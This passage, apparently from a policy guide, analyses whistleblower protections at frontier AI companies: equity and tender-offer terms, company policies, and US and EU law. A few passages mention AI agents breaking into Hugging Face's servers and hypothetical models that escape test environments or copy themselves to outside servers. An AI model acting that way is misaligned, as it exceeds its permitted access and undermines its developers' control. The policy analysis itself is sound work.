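OpenAI told employees that it ran separate sales for former staff to avoid delaying sales by current staff, and to learn how much current staff wanted to sell before it committed to terms for former staff. But a company can collect requests from both groups at once, and OpenAI's December 2024 sale included both.

OpenAI had a better reason for separating competitors' employees. It said the law required it to give certain information to every buyer and seller in the same offer, and in earlier rounds this had included detailed financial data and unannounced deals with Microsoft. The concern is realistic, since Anthropic's chief executive and president, both formerly of OpenAI, seemed to qualify for the 2024 sale, as Goldman noted. A company could instead let an independent adviser read the sensitive papers on these sellers' behalf, if securities lawyers agreed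 that this met the disclosure rules. In either case, the need to protect confidential information can't justify a lower cap on how much these employees can sell.

Companies may also want to reward people for staying. Smalera argues that tender offers have become a form of pay that companies use to keep staff whom competitors are trying to hire. Equal access weakens that incentive. But vested shares are pay for work already done, and an employee who must stay to sell them is, in effect, still earning them. Companies can use new grants and bonuses to reward staying without holding back earlier pay.

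A company can fairly vet private buyers to control who becomes a shareholder. OpenAI's 2023 agreement barred transfers that would leave the company with more than 2,000 registered holders, partly because US law can require public financial reports above that number. But wanting to control who buys shares is no reason to exclude a seller from a tender offer, because the company has already approved the buyer.

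Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball" but was far from the only private company to do so. Another lawyer saw a "plausible argument" that OpenAI's treatment of people who joined competitors worked like a noncompete agreement, and California law voids most of those. That argument might help an engineer who moves to a competitor, but it does little for a whistleblower who is out of work or has joined a nonprofit.

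### An equal-access term

The following wording would sit beside the non-forfeiture term, with the same protection against later amendment.

1. Whenever the Company organises, funds or approves a general sale of its shares, it will invite every holder of vested shares of the same class. All holders will receive the same price, individual cap, opening date and deadline.
2. The Company will not exclude or disadvantage a Holder because the Holder has left, works for a competitor, refused to sign a document, criticised the Company or reported a concern.
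3. If Holders offer more shares than the buyers want, the Company will reduce every request by the same percentage.
4. The Company may exclude a Holder only if the law requires it, or if the Holder refuses confidentiality terms that apply to all sellers and cover only the sale documents. It will give written reasons at least ten working days before the offer closes.
5. An excluded Holder may submit a sale request before the offer closes and ask for a review. An independent reviewer, whom both sides have approved in advance, will decide within ten working days. The Company must prove that clause 4 applies, and it will pay for the review.
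6. If the reviewer finds for the Holder, the Company will admit the Holder to the sale. If the sale has closed, it will buy the shares that the Holder would have sold, at the sale price, within 30 days.
7. The Company will answer a request for a private transfer within 30 days. It may refuse only for a legal reason, or because the buyer is a competitor, and will give its reason in writing.

The sale request in clause 5 establishes what Omar would have done, before anyone knows how the price will move. It also protects the company from holders who claim they had wanted to sell only after the price has fallen. Clause 6 removes the need to value the delay, though Omar could still lose money if the company runs short of cash.

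Clause 4 prevents the company from using its own policies as a test. If it suspects a seller of stealing trade secrets, it can ask a court to freeze the proceeds.

The equal-access term doesn't oblige the company to hold sales. A company could cancel a whole offer to keep one critic from selling, but every current employee would then lose the same opportunity. Equal access therefore discourages retaliation, because cancelling the offer would anger the staff the company wants to keep.

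### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). OpenAI is still private. It filed a confidential prospectus in June 2026, but Altman said in September that it wouldn't rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). By 1 December it expected to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). Until it lists, its former employees will depend on tender offers or permission for private transfers to sell their shares.

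A company loses most of this control once it is listed and the lock-ups end. Until then, it could still favour current staff by releasing their shares first. Anthropic avoided this on the first day of trading by putting current and former employees in one group with a single limit, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026).

Further releases of Anthropic shares, which also cover other holders, fall on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February, according to MarketWatch. Together they free about 1.3 billion shares, and another 1.7 billion follow the company's annual results. This supply could push the price down before some holders can sell. Waiting is risky even for people who are free to sell. Shares in Cerebras, an AI chip maker, fell sharply in the six months after its listing, which hurt employees who had kept theirs,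 according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*. A lock-up that treats everyone alike isn't retaliation, but it can leave a dismissed whistleblower short of money for months. The equal-access term should therefore also cover early releases from a lock-up.

A listing does nothing for unvested units, which still normally lapse on dismissal.

US law also restricts when whistleblowers can sell their shares. It forbids insiders to trade on important information that the public doesn't have, and an undisclosed danger in a new model could easily count. If Ruth sold her shares just before her warning became public, she might face an insider-trading case, and selling to a private buyer who didn't know of the danger could bring a fraud claim. She should get legal advice before selling, even if the company allows the sale.

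## Writing and judging a company's whistleblower policy

Terms on forfeiture and share sales protect what employees already own, while a whistleblower policy covers how they can report a danger and what the company promises not to do to them afterwards. AI company staff set out what they wanted from such a policy in an open letter of 4 June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024).

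Thirteen people signed the letter, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Two former OpenAI employees also withheld theirs, even though the company had by then promised not to cancel vested units. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

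### What the signatories asked for

They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- Companies would not make or enforce agreements against criticism about risks, or punish such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit".
- They would set up a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
- They would let current and former staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
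- They would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

"Hindering" is a well-chosen word because it covers a company that keeps Omar out of a tender offer without cancelling any of his equity. "Vested" is less helpful because it leaves out Ruth's unvested units. The wording also covers only criticism about risk, so it would not protect someone who called the company's shares overvalued.

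### Going public when other channels fail

The demand about confidential information is the most disputed. The signatories would let employees go public only while their company has no adequate anonymous process, or after that process has failed.

They mainly argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments, and none to tell anyone else. Confidentiality agreements then let employees raise concerns only with the company that may be ignoring them. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026) adds recent evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and it kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators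 found it.

Reporting to a regulator may not help if the danger is lawful, because the regulator may have no power to act. Public pressure can work in such cases. OpenAI, for example, did not promise to leave vested units intact until Vox had described its exit papers.

The objections to public disclosure are also serious. Nobody can withdraw a secret once competitors and hostile governments have read it, whereas an agency can quietly drop a mistaken report. OpenAI (2026) still forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, and cites the importance of its technology to US national security. Some warnings are themselves dangerous. If Ruth published the method that defeats her company's safeguards, she would give it to the people she is worried about. A company that fears leaks may also show its test results to fewer people, leaving fewer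 who could spot a danger.

The letter doesn't define when a process has "failed", which leaves open who decides. An engineer who gets a careful answer and still disagrees might honestly call that a failure.

These objections count heavily against publishing technical details, but much less against telling the public that a danger exists. Ruth can say that tests showed users could bypass the safeguards, that she told the company, and that it plans to release the model anyway, without revealing much to a competitor. A deadline can also replace the argument over whether internal reporting has failed, since it is much easier to establish that 30 days have passed without a reasoned answer.

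European law already works roughly this way. According to the EU appendix to OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026), the law may protect public disclosure if an earlier report led to no appropriate action in time, if the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or if going to an authority would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence. OpenAI is therefore already subject to a version of the demand in the EU, but its American staff do not get the same treatment.

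### Eight questions to ask about a policy

Readers can turn the letter into a set of questions for testing any company's policy. Two of the questions, on deadlines and published results, go beyond what the signatories asked for.

1. *Who does it cover?* It should include former employees and contractors, since people often speak only after leaving.
2. *What can they report?* Ruth's concern is a lawful release that she thinks is dangerous. A policy limited to breaches of law or company rules would not help her.
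3. *Can they stay anonymous?* An outside provider should run the channel, and an independent expert should be able to check how it works. Even then, if only six people saw a test result, a report about it narrows the author down to six.
4. *Can a report reach the board without passing through management?* The managers who receive a report may have approved the release that it concerns.
5. *Can they report outside the company?* They should be able to go to public authorities without telling the company, and the rules on independent safety organisations and the press should be clear.
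6. *When must the company answer?* A 30-day deadline is no use if the release is next week.
7. *Does it protect equity?* It should name unvested units, new grants and access to share sales.
8. *Does the company publish results?* Without figures on reports and outcomes, nobody outside can tell whether the channel works.

### Which policies the public can read

Applying the test requires a policy's text, and most frontier companies have not published theirs. In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, began a campaign called Publish Your Policies. Karl Koch, who co-wrote the drafting guide *AI Whistleblowing Law*, founded AIWI. According to AIWI (2025), OpenAI was the only frontier company that had published its policy when the campaign began, and it had done so after the controversy over its exit agreements.

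More than 35 signatories, including former AI company staff, lawyers and academics, have joined the campaign. It asks companies to publish their whistleblowing policies (Level 1) and then evidence of how well their systems work (Level 2). On its campaign page, *AI Companies*, AIWI argues that companies lose nothing by publishing these policies because they contain procedures and guarantees, not trade secrets. The chip-equipment maker ASML and the brewer Heineken publish theirs. AIWI also cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, which found that 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

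Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025, but only for one kind of report. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) says Anthropic was the first AI company to publish without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. In January 2026, OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page one. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs by then, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

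The OpenAI entries below come from its January 2026 policy. The Anthropic entries come from AIWI's account of the December 2025 policy and from a summary that Anthropic updated in July 2026.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who? | Employees, interns, agents and "anyone else providing services"; former staff only under the EU appendix | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners | No full policy public |
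| What? | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that its AI "could pose a risk of harm" | Suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Not public |
| Anonymous? | Yes, through a hotline that its Compliance team manages | Yes, through the outside provider NAVEX | Not public |
| Direct route to the board? | No; Compliance "may escalate" a safety concern to a board committee | None described; an executive receives reports | Not public |
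| Outside reporting? | "Always free" to go to public authorities, without notice | Protected, according to the company | Not public |
| Deadlines? | Two business days and 30 days, for misconduct only | None described | Not public |
| Equity? | Not mentioned | Not mentioned in the summary | Not public |
| Published results? | None | Promises monitoring and reviews; no regular figures | None |

### OpenAI's two tracks

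OpenAI's policy sets a good standard for what staff may report. They need only a reasonable belief that a safety concern "needs to be further addressed", even if nobody has broken a rule. Its examples include "emerging risk from new model capabilities", which would easily cover Ruth's warning.

But OpenAI handles safety concerns differently from misconduct. A misconduct report goes to an investigator, and the company aims to acknowledge it within two business days and give an update within 30. For some kinds of misconduct, including retaliation, it may check on the reporter again after the case closes. A safety concern goes to the Compliance team, which consults experts and may decide that the right people have already made the decision. OpenAI writes that this review is "not considered a formal investigation" and sets no deadline for it. AIWI praised the new timelines without mentioning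 that they appear only in the misconduct procedure.

Employees can get around this problem because OpenAI lists intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. An employee who suspects such a violation should raise the safety concern, but also explicitly report the suspected violation and ask for an investigation.

The position of people who talk to outsiders is much less clear. OpenAI's broad list of authorities includes Congress and the California attorney general, but not independent safety organisations or journalists. The same policy classes "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct that colleagues should report. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in autumn 2026, said they had stayed within their jobs when they dealt with outside groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter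 to the company's oversight bodies, they wrote that internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". They asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with such groups. OpenAI maintains that they broke clear rules. A written list of approved organisations, and of the kinds of information staff may share with each, would have made the dispute much easier to settle.

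OpenAI defines retaliation as "any adverse action" taken because someone raised a concern. This definition is wide enough to include exclusion from a tender offer, but the examples OpenAI gives are dismissal, demotion, reduced responsibilities, harassment and isolation. "Performance management" doesn't count as retaliation, so a poor review followed by a smaller grant would be hard to challenge. The policy's definition of personnel also wouldn't cover a former employee in California whom the company shut out of a share sale.

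### The limits of Anthropic's channel

Anthropic's anonymous channel is narrower and takes reports of suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. Other internal policies cover other misconduct, and staff can raise general safety concerns in a separate forum. But Anthropic writes the RSP and can change it, as it did in February 2026. If it drops a commitment, ignoring it is no longer a breach that anyone can report through this channel.

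Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan when AIWI described the policy. If a report concerns that officer, it goes to the company's president. Both are co-founders with very large stakes in the company, so they are poor substitutes for an independent director.

Anthropic does better on measuring results. It has promised to check compliance through "ongoing monitoring, and both internal and external reviews", which AIWI called a first among frontier companies. If it published the findings regularly, it would reach Level 2. The number of reports a company receives is hard to interpret, because a low number can mean that staff are content or that they're afraid. AIWI cites a study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 US listed companies, which found that companies with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller fines and lawsuits.

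### How outsiders have scored the policies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, has scored these policies on a list of criteria, with up to 10 points for each. Its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (July 2025) also scored ISO 37002, the international standard for whistleblowing systems, as a benchmark. The standard got 8.35, and no AI company reached half of that. The institute repeated the scoring that November, and the last three columns show some of the November criteria.

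| Company | July 2025 average | November 2025 average | People covered | Easy to find | Outside reporting explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.54 | 4.9 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 3.56 | 4.8 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 2.44 | 4.7 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Meta | 2.44 | 2.2 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| xAI | 2.32 | 1.0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

There is some reason to doubt these figures. Google's average more than tripled in four months and overtook OpenAI's, although only OpenAI had published its policy. The institute could use what companies told it privately. Anthropic, for instance, described its policy's coverage and protections in a survey answer, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). A company that answers well can score highly for a policy whose text nobody outside has checked. AIWI also cites a separate Dutch evaluation of more than 70 companies'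 whistleblowing systems, in which Google ranked in the bottom three. Both of the institute's rounds predate the policies that OpenAI and Anthropic have since published.

AIWI examined one company in more depth, comparing OpenAI's 2024 policy with the EU directive on whistleblowing and the best-practice principles of Transparency International, an anti-corruption group. Its reviewers included the academic who convened the work on ISO 37002. AIWI sent OpenAI 13 recommendations and concluded that the 2026 policy fully or partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it saw the recommendations. AIWI still found no right of appeal, no published monitoring, and little evidence that the Compliance team is independent of the company's lawyers and executives.

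### Do staff know about these channels and trust them?

There is little evidence on whether AI company staff know about or trust their company's internal reporting channel, and no AI company publishes data on this. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors at frontier companies, and reports that "a large share" did not know of their company's internal system or did not understand it. AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed. It also campaigns on the issue, and people with a grievance are probably more willing to talk to it, so the real share could be a good deal lower.

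The individual answers are more useful than the overall claim because they suggest what discourages people from reporting. One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken the training on internal whistleblowing. If that is right, employees could reveal that they intend to report just by learning how. Companies can fix this cheaply by training everyone and putting the policy on a public website.

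Some staff behavior also suggests distrust of internal reporting channels. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) describes the fears of more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. Researchers and employees told her they feared executives would choose profits over safety. They may have raised the same fears internally first, so this does not prove that they distrust the channels. However, Korbak and his colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. That suggests many staff felt able to take a position on safety, though signing with hundreds of colleagues is much less risky than reporting alone. The three researchers believe their dismissal has since made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but it is probably true of at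 least some colleagues.

AIWI reports that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had first reported internally, but this figure doesn't measure how much riskier the internal route is. About three-quarters of the people who received SEC awards in 2021 had also started internally, and if most whistleblowers do so, most victims of retaliation will have too. An employer also can't easily punish someone for a confidential report to a regulator if it doesn't know about the report. The figure is still a good reason to see a lawyer before making a serious report, as AIWI advises.

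### What makes a promise binding

In late September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which AI companies agreed, among other things, to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding". Two days later, as Koch and his co-authors point out, OpenAI fired the three researchers, one of whom had been a contact for such an evaluator. Whatever the reasons for the firings, an employee could not have enforced the accord in court.

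A company policy is often not much stronger. Most US technology workers are employed "at will", so the company can dismiss them at any time for any reason the law doesn't forbid. According to AIWI, a policy creates enforceable rights only if it explicitly says so and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them, but standard contracts usually do. US courts have sometimes treated a clear promise in a staff handbook as a contract, but Ruth would have to persuade a court to do the same before she could enforce the policy. The company could also rewrite the policy before the next person reports.

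A *contract term* is better. If Ruth's employment and equity agreements include the promise not to retaliate, she can sue for breach, and the company normally needs her consent to change the promise. The term can also specify the remedy in advance.

A *board resolution* legally binds managers, so it is a sensible way to set up a reporting channel. Directors can use one to give a committee direct access to reports, or to write a promise into the equity plan. But it gives weak protection to employees who use the channel, because directors can usually repeal it at a later meeting and employees generally have no right to enforce it.

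A *legal duty* is the only one of these that the company can't withdraw or persuade an employee to sign away, at least where the statute forbids waivers. But it protects only the people and reports that the legislature thought of.

Even when a promise not to retaliate is binding, the company and the employee can still dispute the reason for a dismissal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections had nothing to do with it and that she was dismissed for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and a promise not to retaliate "because" of a report wouldn't settle the dispute unless it also specified who has to prove the reason.

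### Wording for a policy

A company that wanted a good answer to all eight questions could adopt something like this, after adapting it to local law.

1. This policy protects everyone who works or has worked for the Company, including contractors.
2. They may report any serious risk from the Company's AI, whether or not it breaks a law or a Company rule. A reasonable belief is enough, even if it proves mistaken.
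3. An outside provider will receive reports, anonymously if the reporter wishes, and send every safety report directly to a committee of independent directors. Nobody whose conduct is in question may handle it.
4. The committee will acknowledge a report within two working days and give a reasoned answer within 30 days, or before any release that the report concerns, whichever is sooner. The reporter may appeal to the full board.
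5. A reporter may go to any public authority at any time without telling the Company. The Company will publish a list of independent safety organisations that staff may also consult, and the terms for doing so.
6. If the committee misses its deadline, or if the reporter reasonably believes that serious harm is imminent, the reporter may publicly describe the danger and the Company's response. This does not permit the release of model weights, source code or instructions that would help someone cause harm.
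7. Retaliation includes any loss of vested or unvested equity, a smaller grant, and exclusion from a share sale. If the Company takes such a step within two years of a report, it must prove that it would have done so anyway.
8. Every year the Company will publish the number of reports, how long it took to answer them, what it changed, and how many reporters have left.
9. This policy is part of each person's employment and equity agreements. The Company may not weaken it for anyone it already covers.

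Companies will resist clause 6 most. The policy is still worth having without it. Clause 4 is probably the most valuable part for Ruth, because it requires an answer while the release can still be stopped.

Clause 9 has a gap because many contractors work for a staffing firm and have no agreement with the AI company. The company would have to sign a separate promise to them or require the staffing firm to pass the terms on. Employees who joined before the policy would need a signed amendment. If a company refuses all of this, its workers have only the protection the law provides.

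## Deciding which people and which warnings the law protects

A retaliation law protects a whistleblower only if she belongs to a group it covers, reports a type of danger or violation it covers, holds the belief it requires and tells a recipient it permits. If she fails any one of these tests, she can lose the whole claim.

Two American measures differ widely in which people and warnings they cover. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) is a U.S. Senate bill that three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored in 2025.

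### Which people

SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Ruth would probably qualify if safety testing is part of her job, but a colleague who maintains the servers and comes across the same results would not.

LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* called the coverage in an early version of the bill "close to ideal" because it also included contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

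S. 1792 would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. But it forbids retaliation only by an "employer", which it defines as someone who pays the person for work. If a staffing firm pays a model tester, the AI company could have her removed and then argue that it was never her employer.

Unpaid testers would get no protection. Sayidali and colleagues note that AI companies rely on outside academics and on red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. A company can't fire these people, but it can close their accounts or sue them. Sayidali and colleagues accept that breaking the terms of service can be a fair reason to end someone's access. A law that covered outsiders would therefore need a way to tell a real breach from a pretext.

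### Which dangers

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects employees who report a violation of any law or regulation. The law is broad, but it does not protect an employee who reports a dangerous model that the company may lawfully release.

SB 53 covers lawful dangers only if they amount to a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

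This leaves out many serious risks. Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical model whose cyberattacks could cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Even $90 million is less than a tenth of the threshold, so a warning would qualify only if the attacks also endangered more than 50 people. And if a criminal directed the attacks, the company could argue that the warning didn't qualify because the model had human oversight. LawAI gives the example of a model that helps terrorists build conventional explosives and plan attacks with them. A warning about that model wouldn't qualify however many people might die, because conventional explosives aren't on the list.

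S. 1792 instead refers to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Congress took this phrase from the law that protects federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have applied it for decades without requiring a catastrophe.

The phrase still has limits. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a police chief had warned that understaffing made national parks unsafe. A federal appeals court considered how likely, imminent and serious the harm was. A general fear that AI will one day escape human control could fail on the first two factors. A test log showing that a particular model can already get out of its test environment would be much more likely to qualify.

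A high threshold makes it clearer to companies which reports the law protects, reduces the number of weak reports agencies receive, and limits how many people can take confidential information outside the company with legal protection. These are good reasons to be strict about public disclosure, but weaker reasons to restrict confidential reports to an agency. LawAI suggests that legislators worried about trade secrets could keep the broader standard but protect only reports to a designated government office or hotline.

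### Good faith and reasonable belief

Illinois protects employees who have a "good faith belief" that there is a substantial and specific danger, while the law for federal employees requires that they "reasonably believe" there is one. Good faith depends mainly on whether the person was honest, but reasonable belief also depends on whether a similarly informed person could have reached the same conclusion.

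Suppose an engineer misreads a log and reports that a model has copied itself to an outside server. He is sincere, but anyone with his training would have checked the server's address and seen that it belonged to the company. The law may protect him if it requires only good faith, but probably won't if it requires a reasonable belief.

The results can also be reversed. Another engineer might have solid evidence of a dangerous flaw but report it mainly to embarrass a manager who refused her a promotion. Her belief is reasonable whatever her motive, but under a good-faith test the company could search her messages for signs of resentment and argue that she acted in bad faith. Whether that argument succeeds depends on how the court defines good faith.

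Reasonable belief is the better test for AI hazards because the public benefits from accurate warnings even when they come from angry people. But the drafter should specify whose knowledge determines whether a belief is reasonable. A contractor who has seen one alarming test should not lose her case because managers had reassuring results they never showed her.

The employee should also only have to believe that there is a risk, not that the harm will happen. If Ruth thinks a model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, she doesn't believe the disaster will happen, but she may still reasonably believe that the danger is substantial. The phrase "may pose" in S. 1792 allows for this. Experts disagree widely about AI risk, so a belief can be reasonable even if most of her colleagues reject it.

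### Which recipients

S. 1792 would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General and members of Congress. Inside the company, it would also protect reports to a supervisor, or to a colleague whom the whistleblower reasonably believes can investigate or fix the problem. SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general, to federal authorities and to similar people inside the company. Neither protects reports to journalists or to outside safety organisations such as METR.

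Trade-secret law can put whistleblowers at legal risk even when the recipient is on the list. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. But they must do so solely to report or investigate "a suspected violation of law", as LawAI explains, so the immunity doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law. S. 1792 protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, so a company could argue that the bill doesn't protect someone who revealed its secrets in such a report. A drafter can prevent this by extending the immunity to confidential reports of danger. Until then, a whistleblower should see a lawyer first, and describe the danger without handing over code or technical methods that the agency doesn't need.

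### What applies in the United States today

*Federal law* gives private-sector employees no general whistleblower protection. Congress has instead protected particular groups, such as railway and food workers, and reports on particular subjects. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report securities fraud or breaches of SEC rules (*AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, by two whistleblower lawyers, Bloomberg Government, 2026). Anthropic's staff therefore gained this protection when the company listed in November 2026. It could help an employee who reports that the company misled investors about a dangerous model, but not one who reports only that the model is dangerous.

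Employees often have no violation to report because federal law imposes few duties on AI companies. Merken and Scarcella (2026) write in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it if no data leak, investor impact or consumer harm follows.

California's SB 53 and section 1102.5 are more useful together than separately. SB 53 requires large frontier companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Because breaking those rules is now illegal, section 1102.5 can protect any employee who reports a violation, including an engineer who maintains the servers. An employee worried about a model can therefore compare what the company does with what it has published.

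President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to block state regulation of AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Merken and Scarcella still described California's disclosure duties as law in September 2026.

New York has the most useful general law for this problem. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who report either a violation or what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and allow time for a correction before going to a public body, but they can skip this step in some cases, such as when the danger is imminent and serious. Sayidali and colleagues write that most states protect only reports of legal violations and name New York as the exception, though Illinois's law also covers dangers.

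New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the largest must publish a safety framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The Act's definition of catastrophic risk has the same thresholds as SB 53's. The Act leaves section 740's lower threshold in place and adds duties whose breach a worker can report.

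In other states, a dismissed employee may have to rely on court-made law, which usually forbids firing someone for a reason that violates clear public policy. LawAI warns that even lawyers find it hard to predict when this law will protect a whistleblower.

### What applies in the European Union

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the Union's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. Under the Act's timetable, this protection has applied since 2 August 2026.

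The directive covers far more people than American law does. It protects employees, the self-employed, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants, former staff and people who work for contractors and suppliers. They must have had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true when they reported it, but their motives don't matter. They may go to an authority without telling the company first.

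A report must still concern a breach, not just a danger. But the directive counts technically lawful conduct as a breach if it defeats the purpose of the rules, and it also covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that are very likely to happen. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee who sees a company ignore a serious risk can often present the warning as a suspected breach.

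EU countries apply the directive through their own laws, so it mainly helps people who work in Europe. An engineer in San Francisco probably can't use it against her American employer, even if the company sells its models in France.

### The proposals in Congress

S. 1792 had made no progress since its introduction on 15 May 2025, according to the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* page on congress.wiki, an unofficial tracker. In June 2026, two of the bill's sponsors, Republican Chuck Grassley and Democrat Chris Coons, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The protections had a better chance there than in a standalone bill because Congress passes a defence bill every year.

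The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in a text dated 8 December 2026, has no AI whistleblower section in its titles on procurement and research. The provision could be elsewhere in this very long bill, so whether the amendment survived is unconfirmed. Readers can search the final act for "AI security vulnerability", a phrase S. 1792 defines. The amendment will protect whistleblowers only if the final act includes the provision and the president signs it.

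S. 1792 already covers independent contractors, so the amendment adds less than Sayidali and colleagues suggest when they credit it with extending protection to contractors.

The third proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft with a subtitle on whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues consider it a weaker step forward than the other two.

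The draft may also remove some protection. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes a draft, apparently this one, that would override state laws on AI model development, including California's and New York's frontier safety laws, for three years. It would preserve state laws of general applicability, so sections 1102.5 and 740 should survive, but SB 53's whistleblower rules might not. Losing SB 53 would also weaken section 1102.5, because employees could no longer report breaches of SB 53's duties. Before agreeing to replace state protection with federal protection, a legislator should check that the federal version covers at least the same people and dangers.

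### "Failure to appropriately respond"

Sayidali and colleagues write that the central provision of S. 1792 protects employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger, while the lawyers writing in Bloomberg Government describe it as covering a failure to respond to such a danger. The lawyers' description is closer to the text, which defines an "AI violation" as a breach of federal law or "any failure to appropriately respond" to the danger.

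The difference matters most for early warnings. Suppose Ruth discovers a flaw and emails her manager at once, and the company fires her the same day. It could argue that she had reported a danger but not a failure to address it, since nobody had yet had time to respond. An employee who reported a danger immediately would then have a weaker claim than one who waited. The word "appropriately" is also a problem, because a company that had fixed half the flaw could say that its response was appropriate and that Ruth merely disagreed.

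Ruth has answers to both arguments. She needs only a reasonable belief that the conduct is a violation, so she doesn't have to prove the response was inadequate. She could also argue that running a model with an obvious flaw was itself a failure to respond. A court that looked at the bill's purpose might well agree with her.

The current wording sensibly requires a failure because all advanced AI carries some danger. Tying the report to something the company did or neglected to do stops an employee from turning every disagreement about AI policy into a protected disclosure. But the words "substantial and specific" already exclude general objections to the technology. Protecting an early warning only stops the company from punishing the person who gave it, and does not accuse the company of anything. Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself as well as reports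 of a failure to respond.

### One contractor's warning under each law

Marta, a hypothetical self-employed contractor, tests models for a frontier AI company. She finds that a new model can escape its test environment through a software flaw. It has not done so outside a controlled trial, and the company has broken no law and made no false statement. Marta tells the head of security, who decides to continue testing without fixing the flaw. She then reports the flaw to a government agency, and the company ends her contract.

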